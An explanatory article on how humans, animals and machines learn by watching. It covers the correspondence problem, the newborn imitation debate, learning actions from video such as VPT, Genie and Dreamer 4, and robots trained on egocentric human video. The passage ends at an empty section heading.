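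Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others in ways that changed every episode. The expert first altered each variable in turn to see what happened. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found. The agent learned by behaviour cloning alone. In the demonstrations, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent in episodes where changing D was the best way to change E. The agent ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

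In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that set of five before.

Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and it learned much better when it also had to predict a sentence explaining each result. In a related test, the rewarded object in every demonstration was unique in all three respects, so the actions alone couldn't show which mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

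Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples in which two of the three features mattered. It could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This suggests one way language models could learn about causes from text, which contains many descriptions of experiments with their results and explanations.

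The agents could do this because the demonstrations included experiments and the agents could experiment for themselves afterwards. The tasks were also small, with a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents that act during training to learn more robust strategies than those that only watch.

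## What does a learner need to turn what it sees into its own actions?

A learner that watches another agent has to find movements of its own that would have the same effect. This is called the correspondence problem. For example, a passenger who wants to learn to drive by watching sees only the driver's hands turning the wheel, and sees them from a different seat. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because the training data include the driver's steering angle for every camera image.

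### Matching one body to another

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a demonstrator that starts in some situation and passes through a series of subgoals. The observer must find actions of its own that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals. Differences in viewpoint, body and available actions make this hard, according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from video recorded by cameras people wear.

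Viewpoint can make copying ambiguous even between people of the same build. If a teacher raises her left arm, a pupil who faces her could reasonably copy her by raising the left arm too, or by raising the right one, like a mirror image.

Differences between bodies can force the learner to choose between copying the demonstrator's posture and copying the position of her hand. Suppose her upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long. She holds the upper arm straight out in front and the forearm straight up, so her hand is 30 cm in front of the shoulder and 30 cm above it. A robot has an upper arm of 40 cm and a forearm of 20 cm. If it copies her joint angles, its hand ends up 14 cm from where hers was. To put its hand in the right place, it has to raise the upper arm by 17 degrees and bend the elbow by 97 degrees instead of 90.

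The learner's actions may not match the demonstrator's one to one either. A person slides a bolt with one movement of the thumb, while a gripper may have to close on the bolt, pull it and let go. In the psychologist Louis Herman's experiments, dolphins copied people by waving their pectoral fins when a person waved their arms, and raising their tails when a person raised a leg.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn state the problem formally with two sets of pairs. Φ contains the pairs of states that correspond, and Ψ the pairs of action sequences that correspond. The sets must satisfy the condition

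if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Here xs is the state reached by carrying out s in state x. If the person's shut drawer corresponds to the robot's, and her pull corresponds to the robot's sequence of gripping and reversing, then the resulting states must correspond too.

This condition alone is too weak, because a learner could satisfy it by declaring that every state and every action corresponds to every other. The learner also needs a measure of error, d, and tries to minimize the total error over all the steps. The result is mimicry if d counts only actions, and a form of emulation if it counts only the final state. The robot with the long upper arm has no best way to copy the person until somebody, or some learning process, has chosen d.

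### Seeing one face and feeling another

Babies have an especially hard version of the problem with faces, because they can feel their own faces move but can't see them.

According to Meltzoff and Moore's (1997) theory of active intermodal mapping, babies are born able to represent movements they see and movements they feel in the same form. This lets a baby compare its own attempt with an adult's gesture and reduce the difference.

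*Homo imitans?* (Heyes, 2016) defends a rival theory called associative sequence learning. On this account, a baby learns a direct link between the sight of an action and the motor command for it, and never has to work out that the two are similar. The link forms without reward if the baby sees the action more often while performing it than at other times. For instance, it might see an open mouth in 30% of the moments when its own mouth is opening, but in only 5% of other moments. Babies get this experience from mirrors, from adults who copy them, and from doing the same thing as someone else at the same time. Sounds can also help, if a baby hears the same pop when it opens its own mouth and when it sees another person do so. Further links join familiar movements into new sequences, so a child can learn a new dance made of steps it already knows.

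If similarity plays no part in linking the sight of a movement to its performance, unusual experience should link the sight of one movement to the performance of another. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007 by training adults to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, the sight of a moving index finger activated the muscle of the little finger more than that of the index finger. In another experiment, which Heyes reviews, adults repeatedly tried to copy a facial expression. They improved if they could see their own faces, but not if they had to rely on feeling. An inborn ability to compare seen and felt movements should have helped them in both cases.

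These results support the associative theory in adults, who have had decades to form and change such links. The results can't show how babies acquire their first links.

### Do newborns imitate?

In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that babies could imitate before they had much chance to learn. In their first experiment, an adult showed six babies, aged 12 to 17 days, four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers one after another. Judges watched recordings of the babies without knowing which gesture the adult had shown, and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be imitating them. They chose each of the four gestures significantly more often when the baby had just seen it than when the baby had seen a different one.

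The second experiment used 12 babies aged 16 to 21 days. Each sucked on a pacifier while the adult demonstrated, so the adult couldn't adjust the demonstration to the baby's response. The adult then took the pacifier out and kept a blank face for 150 seconds. The babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult do so than after seeing the adult open their mouth, and opened their mouths more after seeing that gesture. The adult gave no encouragement, and the parents didn't know what the study was about until afterwards, so recent reinforcement is unlikely to explain the result.

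Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, used a larger sample and more comparisons, showing 106 babies 11 displays at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine were gestures or sounds made by a person. The other two were a spoon poking out of a tube, which resembled a tongue, and a box opening, which resembled a mouth. The researchers followed 64 babies across all four ages, after excluding those who slept, cried or missed too much of the testing.

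Babies stuck out their tongues more often when they saw someone else do it than when they saw the objects, the hand gestures or the faces making sounds. But they did it about as often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The study tested nine gestures at four ages. In 14 of these 36 cases, babies made the matching gesture significantly more often after seeing it than after at least one other display. They never made it significantly more often than after all ten other displays. If the researchers had compared only tongues with open mouths, as many earlier studies did, they would have found apparent imitation at one week and at nine weeks.

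In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) listed 11 flaws in the 2016 study. Babies saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds, some were drowsy, and some of the sounds were beyond what a newborn can produce. Only 25 babies completed every test. Meltzoff and colleagues also objected to requiring a gesture to beat all ten comparisons, because a study with an 80% chance of detecting each real difference would detect only about eight of the ten. When they compared responses to the tongue gesture with the average response to the other ten displays, they found a significant difference at every age, of 0.24 to 0.40 standard deviations.

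This objection to the ten comparisons is fair, but averaging creates a different problem. Suppose babies stick out their tongues 0.6 times in 15 seconds when they see any silent, moving face, and 0.4 times when they see anything else. Three of the ten comparison displays were silent faces, so the average for the ten would be 0.46. Babies who saw an adult stick out their tongue would score above this average even though they weren't imitating. Excitement at faces doesn't explain everything either, because the babies in Oostenbroek and colleagues' study responded less to faces that made sounds.

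Defenders of newborn imitation also point out, in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, that most studies that found no effect tested babies more than a week old. In 2021 Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from this literature and found a sizeable average effect. The results varied a great deal depending on which research group did the study, but none of 13 features of the methods explained the variation. Some groups may know how to bring out a fragile ability, or their choices in collecting and analysing data may have produced the effect.

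Tongue protrusion is the only gesture with consistent support, and one gesture is weak evidence for a general matching ability. In *Imitation in Infancy*, parents demonstrated simple behaviours to 162 infants aged 6 to 20 months. The infants showed no mimicry at 6 months, and later began to mimic different behaviours at different ages. This fits the associative theory, in which infants learn the links between seeing and performing actions one by one. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, took Oostenbroek and colleagues' result to show that people learn to imitate. That conclusion is too strong, because an inborn ability can also mature after birth, as walking may do. Supporting the associative theory requires evidence that experience affects imitation.

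### Infants whose parents copy them

Essler, Becher and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated*, studied whether being copied helps babies learn to imitate. They filmed 127 mothers playing with their babies for eight minutes without toys and counted how often each mother copied her baby. At 18 months, the infants took four sets of imitation tests, which involved copying actions such as patting an elbow or making a toy bear dance. These details come from Becher's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Maternal Responsiveness for the Emergence of Imitation* (2023), which contains a manuscript of the research.

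Infants whose mothers had copied them more at 14 months did better on these tests. Eight more imitations by the mother in the eight-minute session were associated with a score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Mothers' copying at 10 months made no significant difference to scores, and their copying at 14 months didn't predict how often infants spontaneously copied them.

The result fits the associative theory, but it is a correlation, and much of the data was missing. Only 57 of the pairs came to the laboratory at 14 months, so the researchers estimated the other values statistically. The analysis also did not account for how well the infants could already imitate at that age. A mother may copy her child more because the child is already good at copying games.

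De Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate (2018), in *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, found a related pattern earlier in life. The activity of four-month-olds' facial muscles was related to how much their mothers copied their expressions. This study is also correlational, but it makes the case a little stronger because it measured the babies' muscles instead of relying on an observer to judge what counts as imitation.

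### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Being copied lets an infant see an action while performing it. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals need to act to connect sight with movement. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in the dark until then. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, while the other rode in a small gondola that a mechanical linkage moved in step with the first. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten could change what it saw by walking.

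The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws before reaching a surface and to blink at an approaching object. They also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, where glass covers a drop, while the riders stepped onto either side. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

The usual conclusion is that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight. But the riders may also have paid less attention, since nothing they did affected the view. The psychologist Richard Walk later found that kittens that couldn't walk about could still learn to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. So moving itself may be the normal way an animal learns this, but not the only way.

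The experiment also concerned the kittens' control of their own bodies, and they had no demonstrator to copy. But if Heyes is right, imitation needs the same kind of experience, because a learner can link the sight of an action to a motor command only if it has issued that command.

### Working out the actions in a video

Machines can learn the link between actions and their visible effects separately from learning a task. An inverse dynamics model receives images from before and after an action and infers the action. This is usually easier than choosing what to do, as the two probabilities show:

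policy: P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics model: P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

Here aₜ is the action at time t and each o is an image. The policy receives only the images up to the present, while the inverse dynamics model also receives the ones that follow. A player standing in front of a tree could do almost anything next, but if the view has turned left a moment later, the player must have moved the mouse left.

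OpenAI researchers used this method in *Video PreTraining* (VPT; Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). They paid people to play the computer game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. An inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings then labelled the actions in about 70,000 hours of video that other players had posted online. The labelled video was enough to train a policy by ordinary behaviour cloning. The researchers also found that about 100 hours of recorded play were enough to train a useful inverse dynamics model.

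Latent action models infer actions without any labels. One network takes two successive images and produces a short code. A second network takes the first image and the code, and predicts the second image. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind model trained on 30,000 hours of video from platform games, limited the code to eight possible values. That is three bits, far too few to describe an image, so the code had to capture whatever most helped to predict the change between images. In these games, that is mostly what the player did.

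A code that means "jump" doesn't specify which button makes the character jump. Genie needed about 200 examples with real actions to translate its codes into button presses in a game that was probably new to it. The resulting policy did as well as one trained with the real actions throughout.

The method can also pick up the wrong change. If a person walks past in the background, the code may capture the passer-by's movement instead of the demonstrator's. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* by adding moving backgrounds to simulated control tasks. The backgrounds made latent actions much less useful, but providing the real actions for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes improved the resulting policies' performance about fourfold.

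*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns a world model, a network that predicts the images that follow an action. The model trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, with the actions provided for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, its predictions scored 85% as high on one measure of image accuracy as those of a model given all the actions, and equally high on another. With 10 hours, they scored 53% and 75% as high. The model could also predict the effects of actions in regions of the game for which it had seen video but no actions.

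| System | Video without actions | Data with actions |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | About 2,000 hours, though about 100 gave a useful inverse dynamics model |
| Genie | 30,000 hours | None for the codes, then about 200 examples to translate them |
| Dreamer 4's world model | About 2,440 hours | 100 hours |

All three systems used video alone to learn most of how their worlds look and change, and needed actions mainly to learn what the controls do. The Dreamer 4 figures measure image prediction, so they don't show that 100 hours of actions would be enough to train a good player.

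The infants in Essler and colleagues' study may have had a natural form of labelled data. When a mother copies her baby, the baby has just issued a motor command and now sees the action from outside. Learning from videos of games is much easier in one respect, because the player in the video and the machine share the same controls and view. By contrast, an inverse dynamics model trained on a robot's own movements won't necessarily recognise the same action when a human hand performs it.

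### Learners that manage without

We can test each thing that a watching learner seems to need by looking for a learner that does without it.

A learner doesn't need any particular sense, but at least one of its senses must pick up the relevant difference. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, began to learn to speak by feeling the position of her teacher's lips and tongue. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn imagine a bird that learns to copy an ultrasonic dog whistle. A person without special equipment couldn't copy the bird, or even tell whether it had copied the whistle, because people can't hear the sound.

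The learner doesn't need the demonstrator's anatomy either, as long as it can produce a similar effect. Parrots, for example, produce recognisable words with a very different vocal apparatus from ours. Engineers can make similar effects the explicit aim. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, describes a system that records a human demonstration and generates commands for different robots to achieve corresponding effects.

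A learner whose body can't perform an action can't copy it but may still understand it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation*, tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms. In eight experiments, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as efficiently as other people, with some variation between individuals. They had never performed these actions, so they can't have relied on motor commands for them.

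Experience of one's own actions is harder to do without, but a machine can use someone else's instead. VPT's policy learned to play before it had pressed any keys, because paid players had supplied data linking key presses to images. A baby has no access to another baby's motor commands, so it has to make the movements itself. In both cases, someone has to use the controls and observe what happens, unless a designer already knows how the controls work and programs that in.

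Whether a learner needs touch depends on the task. An agent playing Minecraft has no forces to feel, but a robot lifting a milk carton has to press hard enough to hold it. If the robot grips the carton from both sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, it must press on each side with a force of at least mg/(2 × 0.5), where m is the carton's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. That is about 1 newton for an empty carton of 0.1 kg and 11 newtons for a full one of 1.1 kg, yet videos of a person lifting the two can look the same. Wang and colleagues also note that images alone can't fully determine the forces and contacts that a robot needs.

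Sight can replace some of what touch provides. An illness at the age of 19 left Ian Waterman without touch or a sense of limb position below the neck, although his muscles still worked. He learned to walk and use his hands again by watching them constantly. His case doesn't show that a beginner could learn without touch, because he had already moved normally for 19 years. A robot could also grip the carton lightly, watch whether it slips and press harder if it does, but it would be learning the force from its own attempts and not from the demonstration.

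A learner doesn't have to be in the same place as the demonstrator or act at the same time. Heyes describes budgerigars that watched a video of another bird either pecking at a stopper or stepping on it to get food. When tested 24 hours later with the same kind of stopper, they still favoured the method they had seen. Learners can cope with larger differences between their situation and the demonstrator's if they know which differences matter. A child who watches a teacher solve one subtraction problem can solve another with different numbers because the steps correspond.

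Whether a learner needs a reason to copy depends on whether we mean being able to copy or actually doing it. A behaviour clone's only reason is the loss function its engineers chose. Adults sometimes copy movements without intending to, even when this interferes with what they are doing. But Japanese quail that watched another quail peck or step on a pedal copied its method only if they had seen it get food.

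Children may copy others for social reasons. *The social function of imitation in development* (Over) reviews evidence that children copy people more closely when they want a good relationship with them. In *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants* (Somogyi and Esseily, 2014), an adult showed infants how to get a toy with a rake. Infants learned best if an adult had copied them during play beforehand, and less well if the adult had only played with them. Those who had played alone didn't learn from the demonstration.

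A short play session is unlikely to have built many new links between seeing an action and doing it. Being copied probably made the infants more attentive to the adult or more willing to learn from her. The same could be true in Essler and colleagues' study, so its results may reflect the infants' motivation as much as their ability to solve the correspondence problem.

### Does understanding need a body?

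Some philosophers think a body matters for more than collecting useful information. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on bodily skills and on being involved in a situation. A person knows how to sit on a chair without consulting a list of facts about chairs, and Dreyfus thought no such list could replace the skill.

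Enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), makes the related claim that a creature perceives by moving about and responding to what happens. In this view, the mind doesn't first build an inner picture of the world and then decide how to act. Varela and colleagues used Held and Hein's kittens as an example, because the riders received nearly the same images as the walkers but didn't learn to use them. Newborn imitation also matters in this debate because, as *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* explains, it could imply that a basic understanding of other people is present at birth rather than learned.

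The opposing view is that a body supplies data, and that another source of the same data would work as well. The kittens fit this view too, because the riders lacked information about how their own commands changed what they saw, and a few days of ordinary movement supplied it. VPT's policy also lacked this information, and other people's recordings supplied it.

The two sides have argued over Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was born blind, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet she talked fluently and was well read, because people had read to her and she had listened to recorded books. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took her as evidence that somebody can acquire common sense with very little use of a body. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with a front and back and an inside and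 outside, that she could feel, and that other people moved her about. The sociologist Harry Collins answered that this is very little body, and that she must have learned to talk about the world mostly by being among people who talked.

Madeleine's case is good evidence that a person can talk sensibly about objects without having handled them. It can't show what a learner with no body could do. Language models come closer to that case, and they discuss chairs, drawers and tools competently. But their training text comes from people with bodies, so the models may depend indirectly on bodily experience, much as VPT's policy depended on paid players.

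Dreyfus later made a more testable claim in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He accepted that neural networks can learn skills without lists of facts, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought our bodies and needs help determine which similarities we notice. If so, the body supplies a preference among patterns as well as data. Engineers could try to provide that preference in other ways, such as more varied examples or corrections from people, and test whether the machine generalises as a person would.

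The stronger claim, that a body is part of what understanding is, can't be tested in this way. If a machine without a body learned to predict and explain actions as well as any person, supporters of the data view would say it understood them. An enactivist could accept every result and still deny that the machine understood, because it would have nothing at stake in what happened. The two sides would then agree about what the machine could learn to do but disagree about what "understanding" means.

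## What have robots learned by watching people?

An operator can record demonstrations for behaviour cloning by steering a robot by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. This takes a robot, a skilled operator and a lot of time. Filming people is much cheaper, so researchers have begun to train robots on egocentric video, which is shot with cameras worn on the head or body and shows the wearer's hands close up. Robots trained on such video have rolled up shirts, sorted playing cards and fitted car parts. Most of them also needed recordings from a robot, though the amount varied widely.

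### Four uses for a video

In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish four ways of using egocentric video. Suppose the video shows someone opening a drawer.

Engineers can turn the video into a robot demonstration. Software estimates where the hand and the drawer are in each frame, then looks for joint angles that would put a gripper where the hand was. Some systems also erase the person's arm and draw a robot arm in its place, so the training images resemble what the robot's camera will show. This can work without any demonstrations recorded on a robot, although one system, WARPED, needs a separate 3D scan of the robot's workspace. A motion within the robot's joint limits may still fail because the gripper can slip off the handle.

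A second approach extracts only selected signals, such as the path of the hand, the part of the handle it touched, or how far the task has progressed. An estimate of progress can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, but it is easy to get wrong, for example because time passes without progress when a person pauses halfway. Errors in the estimate can lead to reward hacking.

Video can also train the part of a network that processes images. The network might learn to fill in hidden patches of a frame, to recognise which frames are close together in time, or to match a clip with its caption. These tasks don't involve robot actions, so the policy usually still has to be trained on robot demonstrations afterwards. The network may also miss details that matter for control, such as the difference between picking up a cup and pushing it, even if it can recognise the cup.

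A network can learn actions and dynamics by predicting later frames, as Dreamer 4's world model does, or by inferring latent actions, as Genie does. A robot can use such predictions to compare possible actions before it moves, but it still needs some recordings that include its own commands.

Many systems combine these approaches and mix human video with other data. Wang and colleagues warn that a good result from mixed data doesn't show that the human video caused it. Researchers have to train the system with and without the video to find out.

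### Twenty thousand hours of hands

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and other places. Software estimated how each person's wrists moved and converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robotic hand with 22 independent movements. The policy learned to imitate people's hand movements by predicting these estimated actions from the images and a written description of the task.

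The researchers then trained the policy on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks at a table, filmed from matching positions. Finally, they trained it on teleoperated demonstrations of the five test tasks, with 20 demonstrations of rolling up a shirt and 100 each of separating and sorting playing cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The full procedure improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy trained only on those demonstrations.

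To find out whether more video helps, the researchers also pretrained policies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, this time without the 4 hours of robot data. The average completion score, where 1 means a finished task, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The policies also got better at predicting hand movements in human videos they hadn't trained on. Their mean squared error L closely followed the formula

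L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours of video to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling. The formula fits the data extremely well, but there are only five data points. It also can't hold indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

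The prediction error closely tracked how well the robot did, so researchers may be able to estimate the benefit of more video without running a robot each time. The policies also transferred to a humanoid robot with shorter arms and three-fingered hands. With some data from that robot, pretraining on human video raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on each of two tasks.

### When the robot can already do most of the task

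Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as just another kind of robot. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that receives images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It had already trained on demonstrations from many robots. They then trained it on equal amounts of human video and robot data from the most similar task. In each of four tests, something appeared only in the human video:

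| Task | What only the human video showed | Hours of human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 3 | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 | 53 | 63 |
| Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 5 | 57 | 78 |

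The first two scores are success rates in percent. The table-clearing score measures how many objects the robot put in the right place, and the egg score is the percentage of eggs it sorted correctly.

The egg task shows most clearly what the human video contributed. Without the video, the robot could pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it chose the carton at random. The video taught it a rule for choosing the carton.

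Human video helped only when the model had first trained on sufficiently varied robot data. As the robot data became more varied, the network's internal representations of human and robot recordings became more similar. This may explain the transfer, although the evidence is a correlation. The robot still needed a large collection of demonstrations from elsewhere, though none from the new kitchen.

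### Half an hour of video and no robot data

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains robots without any robot demonstrations. A person wears camera glasses and performs a task for about 30 minutes. Software erases the person's arm from the images, draws a virtual gripper in its place, and works out the position of each object relative to each hand. It treats the thumb and index finger as the two jaws of a gripper. When the robot performs the task, similar software locates the objects and the robot arm's joint sensors give the position of the real gripper, so the policy receives the same kind of input as in training.

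The robot attempted four tasks, with 40 trials each: putting bread on a plate, taking apart and restacking nested cups, watering flowers with two arms, and turning a crank three times. It succeeded in 92.5% of trials, or 75% with only 15 minutes of video per task. ACT, an established imitation method, succeeded in 51.2% with 30 minutes of teleoperation.

The comparison with ACT changed both the policy and the data. For the bread task, the researchers also trained their own policy on each kind of data. It succeeded in 95% of trials after 30 minutes of human video and 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour produced roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The human demonstrations were also smoother and more varied.

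A further test on the flower task suggests why the method works. A policy trained only on unedited human video succeeded in 7.5% of trials. Training on images of the robot itself, which removed every difference in appearance, raised this only to 32.5%. Adding the positions of hands and objects to the unedited human video raised it to 85%. The policy therefore failed mainly because it couldn't easily work out the spatial relationships from the images, and less because a human arm looks different from a robot arm.

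The same trained policy also ran on three makes of robot arm, though all had simple two-jaw grippers. The method has trouble with tasks that need accuracy finer than about a centimetre, and it assumes that an object doesn't slip or turn once the robot has grasped it. Drawing liquid into a syringe with a many-jointed hand is much harder, which may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues needed 100 robot demonstrations for it.

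### Two hours of demonstrations for a factory job

Robots in car factories have to handle parts that rarely appear in household video. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on video could reduce the number of demonstrations needed for each job. The researchers, from BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics, built a system called FLUX-mimic around a network that predicts video. This network trained on millions of hours of general video and 296 hours of factory tasks, of which 219 hours showed teleoperated robots and 77 hours showed people wearing cameras. A second network learned to turn the first network's internal predictions into robot movements.

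In the main test of data efficiency, a robot with two arms and human-like hands had to take soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in a row of slots. The researchers varied the hours of teleoperated demonstrations and ran 40 trials each time. FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of trials after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two and 95% after eight. After one hour, π0.5 succeeded in 2.5% and a simpler policy trained only for this task succeeded in 7.5%. Even after 32 hours, these two reached 82.5% and 70%.

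FLUX-mimic needed only two hours of recordings with commands, but its video network had already trained on the entire factory collection, which included video of many more robot attempts at the same task. The published training data for π0.5 included no factory tasks. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows how much practice FLUX-mimic would need for a job missing from its earlier training. It is also unclear how much the 77 hours of recordings of people contributed, because no version was trained without them.

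There is better evidence that learning to predict video helps. The robot completed the task in 20 of 20 trials when the second stage of training included both video prediction and actions, compared with 13 of 20 with actions alone. If video prediction made no difference, all seven failures would occur in the same group less than 1% of the time. The system's advantage over π0.5 also depended on the robot. On two tasks with simple grippers, which are closer to what π0.5 had mostly trained on, both systems averaged 60%.

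### Watching first, then practising

A video can show a robot what should happen to an object, and the robot can then find its own way to make it happen. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ordinary videos, including clips from the internet. The software reconstructs how the person's hand and the object moved in three dimensions. It then tries many variations of the commands for a robotic hand in a physics simulator, favouring those that keep the robotic hand and the object close to the motion in the video. Unlike reinforcement learning, this trial and error produces one sequence of movements per video instead of a policy.

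The reconstructions are often slightly wrong, so the simulated hand might start in a position where it immediately drops the object. The researchers held the object in place at first while the hand found a grip. On 655 reconstructed videos, this raised the success rate from 25% to 66%, and two further changes raised it to 71%. All the trials were simulated, and a trial counted as a success if the object stayed within 10 cm of its intended path on average and turned roughly as it should.

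The researchers also ran ten of the motions on a real robot, including whisking, pouring and hammering. They needed no robot demonstrations, but they had to manually align each motion with the robot's workspace. Suitable video was also scarce. Only 83 of the 2,000 clips they sampled passed their checks, although the clips came from a collection already selected for showing hands with objects.

*EgoMatrix* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for the practice in simulation. It then renders images of the simulated robot to match its movements, producing complete demonstrations for training other policies. *DexCast* (2026) criticises earlier methods that reconstruct motion from video for either staying in simulation or just replaying the simulated movements on a real robot. A robot that replays a fixed motion can't adjust if someone has moved the object.

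In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had robots practise in the real world. They replaced the expert who supplies better actions in DAgger with a dynamics model, which predicts the result of an action, and a value model, which estimates how close a situation is to success. They first trained both models and the policy on about a million samples of human video. After a failure, the policy proposes other actions, guided by a similar moment from a successful attempt. The dynamics model predicts where each action would lead, the value model scores the results, and the policy trains on the best action.

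The method still used a fair amount of robot data. The dynamics and value models adapted to robots during three hours of unsupervised practice, which produced about 400 attempts at simple actions such as closing a drawer. For each task, the policy then trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations and two rounds of 20 practice attempts. During these rounds, people reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, but never showed the robot what it should have done.

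Later practice and corrections raised average success over seven tasks and two robots from 40% to 81%. The policy that scored 40% had already trained on the human video and the demonstrations. The video made this practice much more effective. On one robot's five tasks, the full method reached 85.3%, compared with 52% without human video and 65.3% without the three hours of unsupervised practice. With an equal amount of robot recordings in place of the human video, success was 61.3%. The researchers suggest that the human videos covered more varied objects and homes, though the two collections also differed in viewpoint and tasks.

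The researchers tested the corrections by returning a robot to 30 situations in which it had failed. The correction that the models ranked highest worked 19 times, a middle-ranked one 10 times and the lowest-ranked one once. The method worked best for small errors, because there was often no similar successful attempt to guide the correction of larger ones. It also sometimes proposed corrections when the task had become impossible.

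### Learning a task from one video

"One-shot learning" can involve a lot of other data. Zheng and colleagues use the term for a test in which the policy received a single robot demonstration of a new task. The policy scored 88% at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. But it had also trained on 100 human demonstrations of folding the shirt and 100 for each bottle, in addition to the earlier training stages on 20,854 hours of video and 4 hours of robot data. Policies that skipped either of those earlier stages failed.

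A robot can learn from a single new video more easily if it already has the necessary skills. In UniSkill, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, a network extracts codes for skills from a video of a person. A policy trained on robot demonstrations then carries out the matching skills, so the video only has to show the robot which ones to use.

Learning a new skill this way is harder, because one video shows only one route from one starting position. One solution is to use the video to define a reward and let the robot practise. X-Sim, another system in the survey, builds a simulation from human video recorded with a depth camera. It rewards the simulated robot for moving the object as the person did, then transfers the resulting policy to a real robot. *HandMimicX* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to a single human video, to try to learn a skill that works beyond the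 exact movement in the recording.

*Dex-One2Many* (2026) tests whether a robot has learned a skill from a video or only memorised a path. It measures success separately for starting and goal positions that appear in the video and for positions that don't. Without the second measurement, the two would be hard to tell apart. The five tasks include hammering and sweeping, and the real robot is an arm with a many-jointed hand.

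### What the camera misses

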